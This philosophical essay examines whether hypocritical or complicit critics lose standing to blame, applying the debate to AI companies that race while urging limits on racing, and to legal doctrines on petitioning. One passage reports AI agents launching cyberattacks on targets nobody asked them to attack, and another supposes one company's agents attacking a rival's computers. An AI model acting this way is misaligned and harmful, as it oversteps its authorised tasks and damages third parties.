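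Todd thinks this result refutes the theory. He imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris telling Westerners that they have no right to complain, because they hardly noticed a similar attack in Turkey. The charge of bias may be fair, but Todd thinks Westerners are still entitled to condemn the attack. They would be in a much worse position to do so if the terrorists could show that Westerners were murdering civilians too.

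Fritz and Miller reply that much apparent bias comes from limited attention and sympathy. A mother who rages at the drunk driver who hit her child but feels only slightly indignant about a similar case in the news doesn't deny that the other child matters equally. But they accept that someone who really does think Turkish lives are worth less has no right to hold the terrorists to account. They also complain that Todd prejudices his readers by giving the speech to a terrorist.

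A more ordinary example avoids that problem. Suppose an exam supervisor catches Kate and one of his own friends cheating, and reproaches only Kate. She can fairly call this unjust, but she would naturally add that he should blame his friend as well, and that makes sense only if he has the right to blame them both. Todd makes the same point about a man who scolds one colleague for answering emails late and spares another. Todd has the stronger argument, at least about ordinary favouritism, because the supervisor does have the right to blame Kate, even though he uses it unfairly.

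### People who are hard only on themselves

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the equality account with the reverse of hypocrisy. In "hypercrisy", as he calls it, people blame themselves severely for small wrongs and blame others mildly, or not at all, for larger ones. Tierney's *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame* reports his example. Adrian has stolen $10 from a rich person and blames himself severely, but he expresses only mild disapproval of Beth, who has stolen everything a poor person owned. Like Jeff, Adrian treats himself and someone else unequally for no good reason. But Beth can hardly deny his right to criticise her on the ground that he is too hard on himself. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if Adrian keeps his standing, denying equality can't be why Jeff loses his.

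Lippert-Rasmussen suggests instead that hypocrites do not take the norm seriously. Jeff is so untroubled by his own cheating that he can't care much about honest exams, and people have no authority to enforce a norm they do not care about.

Tierney replies that this suggestion fails for the same reason. She imagines a man who punishes himself for every white lie out of self-loathing but barely minds other people's more harmful lies. He isn't serious about honesty either, but a liar he mildly criticises can't dismiss his criticism on that ground. So if hypercrisy refutes the equality account, it refutes Lippert-Rasmussen's as well.

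Tierney's reply does not rescue the equality account, and it makes the puzzle harder. Jeff lacks the standing to blame Kate, but he can certainly blame himself, and his friends can urge him to. Adrian has the standing to blame Beth, but Tierney argues that he may lack the authority to treat himself so harshly. A theory of standing has to explain both differences, and it can't do so by citing a denial of equality or a lack of seriousness, because hypocrites and hypercrites share those faults.

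The account could be repaired by saying that a blamer loses his standing through unequal treatment only when it favours himself. Adrian could then still criticise Beth, and the exam supervisor could still blame Kate. This also matches the ordinary idea that hypocrites make exceptions for themselves. But Fritz and Miller would have to give up their claim that anyone who makes an unjustified exception, even for Paige, thereby rejects equality and forfeits the right to blame.

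### The commitment account

Todd argues, without appealing to equality, that people have standing to blame only if they are committed to the values they invoke. They must endorse those values as genuine and have at least some motivation to act on them. Jeff's cheating matters because it suggests that he lacks this commitment to honest exams. Todd gives the same explanation for why complicity removes standing, though that raises questions of its own.

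The account handles several of the awkward cases well, since the petty critic, the arrogant critic and the supervisor who spares his friend may all be committed to honest exams. But Fritz and Miller point out that Jeff may be committed too. He may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong and have felt some reluctance before he cheated. If that is enough commitment, he keeps his standing. Otherwise, Todd has to say how much more is needed and show that the supervisor still has it.

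Todd also admits that he can't explain why a lack of commitment should remove the right to blame, and suggests that this may be a basic moral fact. Fritz and Miller find this unsatisfying because Bell was asking for such an explanation. But an unexplained principle that gives the right verdicts may be preferable to an elegant derivation that wrongly implies the exam supervisor has no standing to blame.

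Lippert-Rasmussen has another case that is awkward for both accounts. He argues that a blamer can lose his standing through even a minor breach if he willingly commits it while blaming. Suppose that Jeff sat the LSAT honestly, but lectures Kate about cheating while he copies the answers to an online quiz. Kate may surely dismiss his blame, although his offence is trivial beside hers. On a common view, she could dismiss it as hypocritical only if his own cheating was at least as bad as hers.

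The equality account does not easily explain this case, because small wrongs deserve less blame than large ones and Jeff may be willing to accept the small amount he deserves. Nor does the commitment account, because he may care a great deal about honesty in exams that matter. If he had copied the answers a week earlier, Kate would have less reason to laugh. Standing may therefore depend partly on what a person is doing at the moment he blames someone.

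Rossi (2018), in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, defines a hypocrite as someone who has failed to live up to a norm, is disposed to communicate commitment to it, and without good reason is not disposed to accept blame from others for the failure. The norm need not be moral. Someone who recommends a vegetarian diet purely for health and secretly visits steakhouses can be a hypocrite.

Rossi argues that Fritz and Miller's definition misses two familiar kinds of hypocrite. Tartuffe, the religious fraud in Molière's play, scolds others for impiety without caring about it, so he only pretends to blame them. Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher, supported a ban on same-sex marriage while secretly having sex with a male escort. Rossi supposes, for the sake of argument, that Haggard blamed himself bitterly in private. Neither man would then be disposed to blame others and spare himself,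 but both look like hypocrites. If so, the first step of the argument from equality is wrong.

Fritz and Miller answer that their argument covers only hypocrites who really blame. Tartuffe isn't blaming anyone, so there is no point in asking whether he has the right to, although he would lack it if he ever began to blame sincerely. This reply saves their argument by narrowing it. Critics who call someone a phony usually mean a person who, like Tartuffe, does not believe what he preaches, and the equality account was not meant to cover such people.

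Rossi defines hypocrisy but, as Fritz and Miller note, does not show why hypocrites of this kind lose standing. The definition is still useful to an onlooker, who can see how Jeff reacts when Kate mentions his own exam but not whether he feels guilty.

### People who would have done the same

Todd uses three shopkeepers to ask whether a hypocrite must have done anything wrong. Each is furious to hear that someone has been shoplifting from him. Simon regularly steals from other shops. Sebastian has often set out to steal from them, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel would love to steal but has no car and no suitable shops within walking distance.

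Todd thinks all three equally lack standing, because none of them is committed to the norm against stealing, and only luck has kept Sebastian and Samuel from breaking it. Some philosophers call this "subjunctive hypocrisy", because it concerns what a person would have done. On this account, someone who accused Kate would lack standing if he sat the exam honestly only because nobody offered him the answers.

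If Kate says "You would have done the same" and means that anyone with her upbringing would have cheated, she is suggesting that she is less to blame than people think. That is a partial defence of her conduct, and she could offer it even to an accuser with no faults. She challenges her accuser's standing only if she means that he in particular has no objection to cheating.

Jessica Isserow argues, to the contrary, that merely being disposed to do the same does not cost a person standing. There are good reasons to agree. Samuel has stolen nothing, so he has not excused himself for any theft. Sebastian is a harder case because he did set out to steal. It is also much easier to establish what people have done than what they would have done, and if a guess about temptation were enough to disqualify a critic, hardly anyone could criticise.

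The equality account doesn't settle whether Samuel loses the right to blame. Fritz and Miller define a hypocrite as someone who has broken the norm, which he hasn't. But the later steps of their argument depend only on his disposition to blame others and not himself. If he has that disposition, those steps imply that he loses the right to blame, just as Simon does.

### Losing moral authority

*Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein 2017) explains the loss of standing in terms of a person's moral authority in a community. Some people's moral judgments count for more than others'. We ask these people what to do in doubtful cases and mind more when they disapprove of us. Isserow and Klein compare their role to that of a government, which makes laws, decides whether someone has broken them and punishes offenders. On their account, a hypocrite is someone who has undermined his claim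 to this authority because his conduct does not match his judgments.

People usually gain this authority by moralising. Listeners assume that someone who condemns cheating does not cheat, so they esteem him before they have seen much of his conduct. Isserow and Klein compare this to buying now and paying later. If Jeff had made his name at college as a campaigner for honest exams, he would have received esteem in advance, and the discovery of his own cheating would harm him far more than it would harm an ordinary candidate. But moral authority comes in degrees and can be very local. Even a student who lectures a few friends about cheating is claiming a little of it.

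This explains cases that the equality account leaves out. A man who praises early rising but stays in bed is a hypocrite, although he has blamed nobody. Isserow and Klein also point out that seventeenth-century audiences recognised Tartuffe as a hypocrite, even though the Catholic Church of the time had little commitment to human equality.

The account also applies easily to companies. People often accuse corporations of hypocrisy by comparing their statements with their conduct, without first deciding whether a corporation can feel indignation. Fritz and Miller reply that if a group can make pronouncements and act on them, it can presumably also hold others responsible and make unfair exceptions for itself. That is a sensible answer, though it moves away from the feelings with which their account of blame began.

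Fritz and Miller mainly object that Isserow and Klein discuss authority, which is different from the right to blame. A person with no authority can still have a right to resent an injury. The right also covers feelings that nobody else knows about, where influence over an audience is irrelevant. For example, an animal rights campaigner who occasionally eats bacon, feels awful and openly admits it may well lose influence over her fellow campaigners. But she holds herself to the same standard as everyone else, so Fritz and Miller see no reason why she cannot be angry at other people who eat meat.

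The distinction is a good one, but people who blame publicly are often trying to exercise the sort of authority that Isserow and Klein describe. When a company that presents itself as a model for its industry condemns a competitor, it wants the rest of the industry to join in. If its own conduct is no better, it loses some of its power to bring that about, whether or not it keeps the right to disapprove.

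### Better than silence

All these accounts leave the awkward question of how Jeff's reproach could be wrong when it can seem better than silence. It was accurate and may do Kate good, and if he had kept quiet, she might never have thought seriously about her cheating.

In *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, Upadhyaya (2023) answers that an act can be better than nothing and still be wrong, if something better was possible with little extra sacrifice. In an example Upadhyaya takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a man risks his life to enter a burning building and finds a baby and a caged parrot. He could carry out both, but the load would be heavy and awkward, so he saves only the parrot. This is better than saving neither, but it is plainly wrong, even if he had no duty to go in.

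For Jeff, the better course is what Upadhyaya calls mutual deliberation, in which people guilty of similar wrongs reason together about what each of them did and should now do. In Upadhyaya's own example, Amy and Blake have each publicly shouted an insult, hers racist and his about caste. Blake knows from experience how someone comes to do this and how hard it is to apologise properly. If he talks about his own case, Amy may learn more and will probably be less defensive. He is also less likely to exaggerate her fault when his own is being discussed too.

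If Blake blames Amy hypocritically, half of this conversation is impossible. Admitting that he did something similar is not enough to fix this, because he could admit it, tell Amy to stop changing the subject, and still be a hypocrite. He has to be willing to discuss what he did.

Upadhyaya accepts that such conversations can go badly, since two wrongdoers may end up excusing each other. Keeping quiet about a fault may also be justified when admitting it could have very serious consequences, such as prison. But embarrassment is rarely a good enough reason to keep quiet, especially in front of someone who has done much the same.

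This explains better than the equality account why most of us would prefer Jeff's reproach to none. If his blame treated Kate as an inferior, it would be much less clear that he should speak. But Upadhyaya deliberately sets standing aside and offers no theory of it. The account gives Kate a complaint about how Jeff blamed her and leaves open whether she may also ignore what he said.

### What Kate may ignore

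Tierney, following Lippert-Rasmussen, describes standing as the moral authority to demand a response to one's blame, such as an apology or an attempt to make amends. If Jeff lacks that authority, Kate may set his reproach aside. She can reply "look who's talking" without explaining herself or showing that she was right.

This account fits spoken blame best. If Jeff keeps his indignation to himself, he makes no demand that Kate could set aside. Fritz and Miller, and Todd, would say that he still lacks an entitlement to feel indignant. That is harder to define than a failed demand, and a sceptic may suspect that the only thing wrong with Jeff's private indignation is that he feels none towards himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never blames himself for it. The colleague is already annoying, and becomes more so when he complains that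 you were slow to reply. But he voices that complaint, so the example is less informative about private indignation.

Even when Kate may ignore Jeff, that doesn't excuse her from answering anyone else. The honest candidates who competed with her for places can still demand an answer, and so can the people who run the exam.

She also hasn't shown that Jeff was wrong about her, just as the smoker's son didn't show that cigarettes were safe. Jeff can't restore his standing by proving that she cheated, because she never denied it. If one AI company condemned another for racing while racing just as hard itself, the second could reasonably decline to apologise to the first, but a legislator listening to them would still have to find out whether the racing was dangerous.

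## When the company helped cause what it condemns

A company that races may also be part of the reason its rivals race. If so, the rivals have another reply to its criticism, one that would be valid even if the company were not hypocritical.

Suppose Kate bought the LSAT answers from a tutor who has never cheated on an exam and never would. If he tells her she ought to be ashamed, she can reply that he sold her the answers, even though she can't say he did the same thing.

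Cohen called this kind of reply "You're involved in it yourself". Philosophers now usually speak of complicity. Yaure lists freedom from complicity among the three most commonly cited conditions on standing, though philosophers do not agree that all three are necessary.

### From giving orders to selling arms

The passages that Todd quotes show that Cohen had a wide range of cases in mind. The critic may have ordered the act, asked for it or forced it. He may have started the quarrel, helped with the act, or supplied the means, perhaps by selling the weapons. Or he may have left the other person with no reasonable alternative. The act is largely the critic's fault in some of these cases, but in others he only helped.

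Cohen's main example is a Nazi officer who orders a subordinate to do something terrible and threatens to kill him if he refuses. Cohen allows that the subordinate should have refused and accepted death. Even so, the officer cannot condemn him for obeying.

"Look who's talking" works differently, because it compares two people's records. In Cohen's example, Shapiro complains that Goldstein didn't come to the club last night, and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed two evenings last week. Shapiro could defeat this reply by pointing to a relevant difference, such as having been in hospital. Kate's reply to the tutor makes no comparison, so she doesn't have to claim that selling answers is as bad as using them. On Cohen's view, she doesn't even have to claim that selling them is wrong, since a critic's involvement counts against him "whether or not what you did was wrong".

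Her reply works only against the tutor, just as the subordinate's works only against the officer. Everyone else is free to condemn her and the subordinate, though an outsider may lack standing for some other reason. A reply to Cohen that borrows his title, *Casting the First Stone*, argues that he had no standing to criticise Israel's condemnation of terrorism, because his criticism was ungrounded and came from anger. Sometimes it is also hard to find an outsider. Philosophers of criminal law ask whether a state may punish crimes in which it is complicit. If it may not, there is usually nobody else to hold the trial.

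Cohen also remarked that involvement can give someone a duty to condemn an act that he has no right to condemn. This is consistent if the right and the duty concern different people. If the officer reproaches his old subordinate after the war, the subordinate can tell him to keep quiet. But the survivors may have a claim to hear him say that both giving the order and obeying it were crimes. If he says nothing, they may conclude that he still approves.

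### Whether complicity is really hypocrisy

Todd argues that complicity is not a separate way to lose standing. He first sets aside replies that are really excuses. If a gunman forced Kate to copy the answers, she is not to blame, whoever criticises her. Kate is challenging her critic's standing if she would accept the same criticism from a bystander, but if she wouldn't accept it from anyone, she is making an excuse by denying that she is to blame.

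For the remaining cases, Todd compares two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Each hears rumours of an escape and orders a soldier, Thomas, to check the fence and sound the alarm if he sees anyone getting out. Thomas sounds the alarm, and the prisoners die. Steffen, a typical Nazi, approves and so has no standing to blame Thomas. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and keeps his post because he can save more prisoners that way. He had to send somebody, and he picked Thomas as the man most likely to take pity and report that he had found nothing. If Thomas protests that Jonas gave the order, Jonas can answer that Thomas should have disobeyed it.

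Both commanders gave the same order, so they are equally responsible for what Thomas did. Todd concludes that they differ in standing because only Jonas is committed to the values that condemn it. A critic's involvement therefore matters only as evidence that he lacks this commitment. His past conduct can also be evidence that he lacks it, and Todd thinks both of Cohen's replies are only about this lack of commitment.

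The philosopher Matt King objects with a much milder case. Charlie knows Linus is trying to lose weight, but takes him to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong, since he might reasonably have expected Linus to resist, but is still badly placed to complain. Todd replies that Linus is really accusing Charlie of not caring enough about the diet.

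This reply requires more of Charlie than Todd's own definition of commitment does, and Charlie may well meet that definition. If Charlie has to care "enough", Todd must again say how much is enough, which was his difficulty with Jeff.

A harder case for Todd is a mother who hates drunk driving. She refuses her son the car keys all evening, but at midnight, worn out by the argument, she hands them over, and he drives into a wall. She is clearly committed to her principle, but if she rages at him as though the crash were entirely his fault, he can fairly answer, "You gave me the keys." If she first admits that she should never have given in, she can be as angry as she likes. Todd seems right that involvement alone does not silence a critic, since Jonas may blame Thomas. But the mother's problem is that she leaves out her own part, which she can do however committed she is.

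Cornell and Sepinwall (2020), in *Complicity and hypocrisy*, give another reason to doubt that standing depends only on commitment. They ask why a state should exempt people from laws that their consciences forbid them to obey. The usual answer is that acting against one's conscience is painful, but laws also disrupt nonmoral projects that matter deeply to people, and the state makes no exceptions for those. Cornell and Sepinwall look instead to the connection between conscience and moral address, the practice of making moral claims on one another. If living by a conviction affects how a person can address others about it, a pacifist whom the state forces to fight may lose some of her ability to speak against war, even though she is as committed to peace as ever.

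### Companies that give each other a reason to race

AI companies often say they have no reasonable alternative to racing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to Soares, the usual excuse from the companies' leaders is that they can't stop the race but can take part in it more safely than their competitors.

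But the companies themselves keep this race going. OpenAI has to keep up with Anthropic, which has to keep up with OpenAI and Google. Some of their leaders also helped start it. Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then turned to building a superintelligent system himself.

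If Anthropic publicly reproached OpenAI for racing, OpenAI could reply that Anthropic races too. Anthropic could answer with its belief that having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer. If that is true, it is a relevant difference between the two companies, like Shapiro's stay in hospital. But OpenAI could also reply that it races because Anthropic does. Anthropic's answer would not help against this second reply, at least on Cohen's view, because the reply does not depend on Anthropic having done anything wrong.

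On Todd's view, OpenAI would also have to show that Anthropic is not committed to slowing down. Anthropic could compare itself to Jonas, who takes part in something terrible to limit the harm. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because Jonas gives his order hoping that Thomas will disobey it, whereas Anthropic wants its models to succeed and earns money when they do.

Anthropic might object that competing with someone does not make you complicit in what they do. An accomplice usually intends to take part, and Anthropic does not want OpenAI to go faster. If a baker starts opening at six, the baker across the street may start opening at five, but we wouldn't call the first baker an accomplice.

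This is a good objection when the complaint is about a particular decision. If OpenAI skipped its safety tests to release a model early, competition from Anthropic might explain the hurry, but OpenAI would still have made the decision, and Anthropic could fairly criticise it. The objection is much weaker when the complaint is about racing, because no company can race alone and each gives the others their reason to continue.

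Todd's point about excuses creates another problem for a company that blames its rivals for racing. If competition leaves the company no reasonable alternative, its rivals have the same excuse, and nobody is to blame. If the rivals could have slowed down, the company probably could have too. To blame them and excuse itself, it would have to show that its own position was harder than theirs, which is difficult for a company in the lead.

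Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is well placed to blame the other for racing. Either can still describe the race, because it can do so without asking a rival to apologise or answer for anything. Much of Amodei's essay is description of this kind. He writes that one of the two things that changed his mind was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He warns against treating it as one company's failure, says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and urges every leading developer to act as if this one had happened to them. OpenAI can hardly answer that Anthropic was involved too, since Amodei has come close to saying so himself.

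A company can also ask a legislature to end the race, which doesn't require its rivals to accept any reproach from it. If OpenAI objected that Anthropic's racing forces OpenAI to race, that would give the legislature a reason to bind them both. The rivals did not object this way in September. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though more cautiously, as Goertzel notes.

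### Whether the company should keep quiet or speak up

There is still a serious argument that a company in the AI race should say nothing. A tutor who condemns cheating while selling answers could do more to reduce it by closing his business. Until he does, his speeches mostly benefit him, because they encourage people to blame someone other than him for cheating.

Judging by Anthropic's behaviour, CA23 (2026) thinks in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the company means to race as fast as possible to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then to pause and use its lead for safety research. If this is right, Anthropic's position would be especially awkward, because racing is part of its plan, and when it deplores the race it sounds more like Steffen than Jonas. CA23 also expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research that is supposed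 to justify the plan.

Soares also thinks the companies' excuse is inadequate. But he thinks anyone who builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has a duty to change the circumstances, which implies that the companies should speak.

Such a duty makes sense because the companies rely on those circumstances to justify what they do. A doctor who rations a scarce drug may be justified in turning patients away, but only if she keeps asking for more of the drug. If she stops asking, the patients may wonder whether the shortage suits her. Similarly, a company that says competition forces it to build dangerous AI has to try to change that competition. It can do some of this alone, but it can't impose limits on its rivals, so it has to ask somebody who can.

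Its involvement strengthens this duty. The company has helped to create the danger, knows things about its own models that outsiders do not, and has influence. CA23 argues that Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but among its points in the strategy's favour is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A company that defends its racing on this ground should use that influence to get the race under control.

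The case for speaking is stronger. The argument for silence shows that the tutor should stop selling answers, but not that he should keep quiet about cheating until he does. Someone who starts a fire and refuses to put it out should at least call the fire brigade. If the companies said nothing, legislators would have to learn about the race from people who know less about it.

But Soares asks a company to do everything in its power, and calling for regulation is only part of that. He would also expect it to be frank about its own role. Soares says that in the interview with Anderson Cooper, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. If Anthropic has a special duty to warn people because it helped create the danger, it can't fulfil that duty by telling them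 the worry is mainly about other companies.

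## From blaming others to demanding a law

Philosophers built their theories of standing on cases in which one person blames another for something already done, as when Jeff reproaches Kate for cheating or the tutor tells her she ought to be ashamed. A company that asks Congress to regulate AI is doing something different, just as a person can ask for a speed limit without blaming anyone. A theory of blame may therefore not apply to the company's request. Fritz and Miller, for example, limit their argument to blame.

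Suppose Martin lives on a street so narrow that parked cars have twice held up an ambulance. He parks there himself. He could blame his neighbour Ruth for parking there, or order her to move her car. He could ask the council to ban parking along the whole street, including outside his own house. He could tell a council committee that he watched the ambulance wait for four minutes. Or he could ask the council to let him draw the map of where people may park.

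An AI company can likewise blame a rival for racing, demand that the rival stop, propose a law, testify about what its models have done, or seek a role in drafting the rules. Newspapers may describe any of these as a call for restraint, but a charge of hypocrisy is stronger against some than others. Ruth's retort that Martin parks there too works much better against his reproach than against his evidence about the ambulance.

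### Reasons that depend on who is speaking

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) explains the difference in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* by imagining that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, and a whimper might be enough. Your pain is a reason for anyone who can relieve it to do so. Or you could demand that he get off, which means claiming the authority to tell him to move. If you have that authority, your demand gives him a new reason to move, and he owes you an answer if he doesn't.

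Darwall calls this new reason "second-personal" because it exists only where one person can hold another to account. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups creates such a reason. A doctor who tells the private that exercise would make him healthier only points to a reason he already had.

In *On Losing One's Moral Voice*, Tognazzini uses this distinction to argue that hypocrites can no longer create second-personal reasons by blaming people, though they can still point out reasons that exist without the blame. For example, Kate can admit that she ought to apologise for cheating but deny that Jeff's hypocritical demand for an apology gives her another reason to.

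Tognazzini borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, who imagines ordering someone not to park on the public street outside his house. There may be good reasons not to park there, but Watson's order is not one of them, because he has no authority over the street. Tognazzini thinks Martin's own parking affects his reproach to Ruth in a similar way.

Tognazzini admits he does not know how hypocrisy takes this authority away, but he finds one possible explanation in Darwall's work. When I demand something of you, I assume that you could make the same demand of yourself from a point of view we share. If Martin has one rule for Ruth and another for himself, there may be no shared point of view for her to adopt.

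The explanation fits a demand for an apology better than a demand to stop. A man who often treads on people's feet can still tell you to get off his, and you should do so at once, whatever his record. He is in a weaker position to demand an apology afterwards. Similarly, if OpenAI's agents were attacking Anthropic's computers, Anthropic could tell OpenAI to call them off, whatever Anthropic's own agents had done the month before. OpenAI can more easily resist a demand that it stop racing, because it can tell Anthropic to stop too, and can add that Anthropic is part of the reason it races.

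Testimony doesn't depend on this sort of authority. When Martin describes the delay, he asks the committee to believe him. If they do, the danger to patients gives them a reason to act, and his testimony is only how they learned of it. They may wonder whether he exaggerated, but that is a question about his credibility.

A proposed law is more complicated because laws make demands on people. Darwall argues that lawmakers address a law to the people it covers, who must answer for breaking it, so it is more than a standard for judging conduct. But the authority to make this demand belongs to the legislature. If the council bans parking, Ruth and Martin must both move their cars because the council has made a rule. Ruth can't leave hers there on the ground that Martin suggested the ban and used to park there himself.

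A petition is arguably itself a demand on the legislature, at least for a hearing. Darwall allows that some claims oblige the other person only to consider them. Perhaps a hypocritical company loses even this claim, and a senator is free to throw its letter away. But if the letter describes a danger to the public, she still has to deal with the danger, because she is accountable to the public for doing so.

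A senator also need not act at the company's request. Tognazzini describes a candidate who decides after careful thought to support an immigration policy, and then receives a letter urging the same vote for racist reasons. The candidate can vote for the policy and truthfully say that the letter had nothing to do with it. A senator who thinks Amodei is a phony can say much the same about voting for a law that requires companies to test their models.

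Another of Tognazzini's examples suits Amodei even better. In 2012 Barack Obama announced that he had come to support same-sex marriage. Tognazzini thinks that Obama, even if he sincerely regretted his recent view, was in no position to rebuke a Republican colleague who still held it. But he could explain to the colleague why he had given it up. In 2023 Amodei thought that pausing AI made little sense. He can hardly scold people who still think so, but he can tell them what changed his mind, as he did in September.

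### Testing each theory on a law for everyone

To apply the moral equality account to a proposal, we have to change its first premise. Fritz and Miller begin with someone who is disposed to blame others but not himself, so we would need to begin with a company that is disposed to bind others but not itself. If a company proposes a rule for every developer and would obey it, the new premise is false and the argument does not apply to it, even if the company is racing when it makes the proposal.

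The same company may still be too quick to blame its rivals and too slow to blame itself. In that case Fritz and Miller's original premise is true, and the company forfeits the right to blame its rivals for racing. To show that it also forfeits the right to propose a law, a critic would have to extend the argument. The critic could say that this right also rests on equality and that people who reject equality lose it. But Fritz and Miller make an exception for inalienable rights, and the right to ask for a law is a good candidate. A man who thinks that women should not vote openly rejects political equality, but he can still vote and write to his representative.

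The verdict changes if the company wants an exemption, like the rose grower who wanted a hosepipe ban for everyone else. The first premise then holds, because the company is disposed to bind others and not itself. Whether the next premise holds depends on the company's reasons for wanting the exemption. A parking ban can reasonably exempt ambulances, and a testing law might exempt developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous. But a company's claim to be careful is a poor reason if the purpose of the law is to find out who is careful. If the company has no better reason, it rejects the impartiality on which the account relies, and would lack standing to reproach rivals who resisted the rule. The legislature could still remove the exemption and pass the rest of the law.

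On the commitment account, a company's standing depends on which value it invokes. If Martin believes that nobody should ever park on the street, parking there himself is evidence that he isn't committed to his principle. But he may believe only that the street should be clear, and that one empty space in a row of thirty cars would not let an ambulance through. He can be fully committed to that and keep parking there until the ban starts. Amodei's remark that building AI too fast is reckless resembles the first belief, and his request for limits on all companies at once resembles the second.

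If Anthropic is not committed even to joint limits, then on this account it lacks the standing to blame others for opposing them. But it would be odd to conclude that it also lacks the standing to propose them. Legislators trade votes on bills they care nothing about, and lobbyists propose laws because they are paid to. We may think less of them, but a sponsor's indifference to air quality does not make a clean-air bill out of order. The premise that a proposer needs the same commitment as a blamer therefore fails.

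Piovarchy's *Epistemic hypocrisy and standing to blame* (2024) extends the commitment account to norms about forming beliefs and handling evidence. Someone who culpably breaks such a norm can lose the standing to blame others who break similar ones. On this view, a company that had been culpably careless with the evidence in its letter to Congress could lose the standing to blame a competitor for careless claims about safety, but it could still give Congress better evidence later.

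A request for an exemption would be much stronger evidence against a company's commitment than racing is. A company that races before there is a law can argue that its competitors would otherwise overtake it. It can't use that excuse for wanting an exemption, because the law would hold its competitors back.

Isserow and Klein's account is harder for a company to escape, since it covers people who preach without blaming anyone. Isserow and Klein think moral authorities not only pass on reliable information but also help settle what their community counts as wrong and how seriously it takes an offence. For instance, everyone may agree that racial slurs are wrong, while respected members of the community help settle which words are slurs. A leading AI company can similarly help settle whether engineers in its industry treat an AI agent's break-in as a scandal or as an ordinary bug. If the company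 behaves badly, it loses some of this influence, even if it only ever asks for rules that would bind everyone.

Hypocrisy damages a company's moral authority, but a company does not need moral authority to propose a law. Isserow and Klein, following the philosopher David Estlund, warn against confusing experts with bosses. A company that petitions a legislature is asking the legislature to be the boss. Asking for an exemption would damage the company's authority more, because it would be trying to tell its community how to behave while excusing itself. Even then, the legislature could use the company's information without treating it as a moral leader.

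### The railroads and the truckers

American courts have had to decide whether a bad motive can make it illegal to ask for a law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, petitioning the government does not break antitrust law, even if the petitioners hope to harm their competitors. *The sources of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine* traces the doctrine to two cases, from 1961 and 1965.

In the earlier case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads. The railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks and had hired a public relations firm to campaign for tougher laws on heavy vehicles. According to the truckers, the campaign persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The firm also disguised the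 railroads' publicity as the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens and civic groups.

The trial court found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and held that the railroads had violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that people's right to tell the government which laws they want cannot depend on why they want them. People often seek laws that will help them and hurt their competitors, and Black thought that such people probably supply much of the information governments act on. If the law disqualified everyone with a financial interest, the government would lose that information, and those people would lose the right to petition when it mattered most to them.

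The truckers had run a similar campaign, asking people from other industries to lobby legislators without revealing who had sent them. The railroads made a legal version of the tu quoque argument, saying that the truckers therefore should not be allowed to sue over the same conduct. The Court did not rule on this argument because the railroads won on other grounds.

Black allowed an exception for a campaign that appears to seek a law but is a "mere sham" to cover a direct attempt to interfere with a competitor's business. The railroads' campaign was not a sham, since nobody denied that they wanted the laws. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case in which trucking companies accused their rivals of joining together to fight the companies' applications for operating rights through agencies and courts. The Court let the suit go ahead because, if the accusation was true, the rivals were using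 the proceedings to keep competitors away from the agencies and courts, which would do damage whatever the officials decided.

An AI company that sincerely wants a testing law, and would also be pleased if the law caused trouble for a rival, is in much the same position as the railroads. Its campaign would be closer to a sham, in a moral sense, if it did not want the law and supported it to attract customers who care about safety. It is hard to believe that Anthropic supported the three state laws for that reason, because it would have risked helping to pass laws it did not want.

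### Coming to court with clean hands

Another legal doctrine, known as unclean hands, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Courts of equity, which developed to give remedies where strict legal rules fell short, may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the matter before them. *Coming into Equity with Clean Hands* (Chafee, 1949) sets out the usual explanation, which is that a court that tries to enforce good faith in defendants must insist on it in plaintiffs too. This is close to the nonhypocrisy condition.

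The U.S. Supreme Court's *Precision Instrument Manufacturing Co. v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery Co.* (1945) shows how the unclean hands doctrine works. Automotive made torque wrenches. Larson, who had helped found a competing company, applied for a patent on a wrench and lied about who had invented it and when. Automotive's lawyer learned of the lies, but the company didn't report them to the Patent Office. Instead, it took over Larson's application in a private settlement, obtained a patent from it, and later sued Larson's company for infringement. The Court refused to help Automotive, although its opponents had hardly behaved better.

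The Court said that a court of equity "does not demand that its suitors shall have led blameless lives". Only misconduct in the matter at issue counts, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933) required that it have an "immediate and necessary relation" to the relief the plaintiff seeks. Automotive could still have enforced its patents if its managers' misconduct had been unrelated to them.

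Anthropic's racing is also directly related to the limits on racing that it seeks, but its request differs from Automotive's. Automotive wanted a court to enforce its private rights against particular opponents, and would have profited from a fraud it had helped to hide. Anthropic is asking for a public rule that would limit its own racing as well. If the legislature passes the rule, Anthropic gets no exemption from it.

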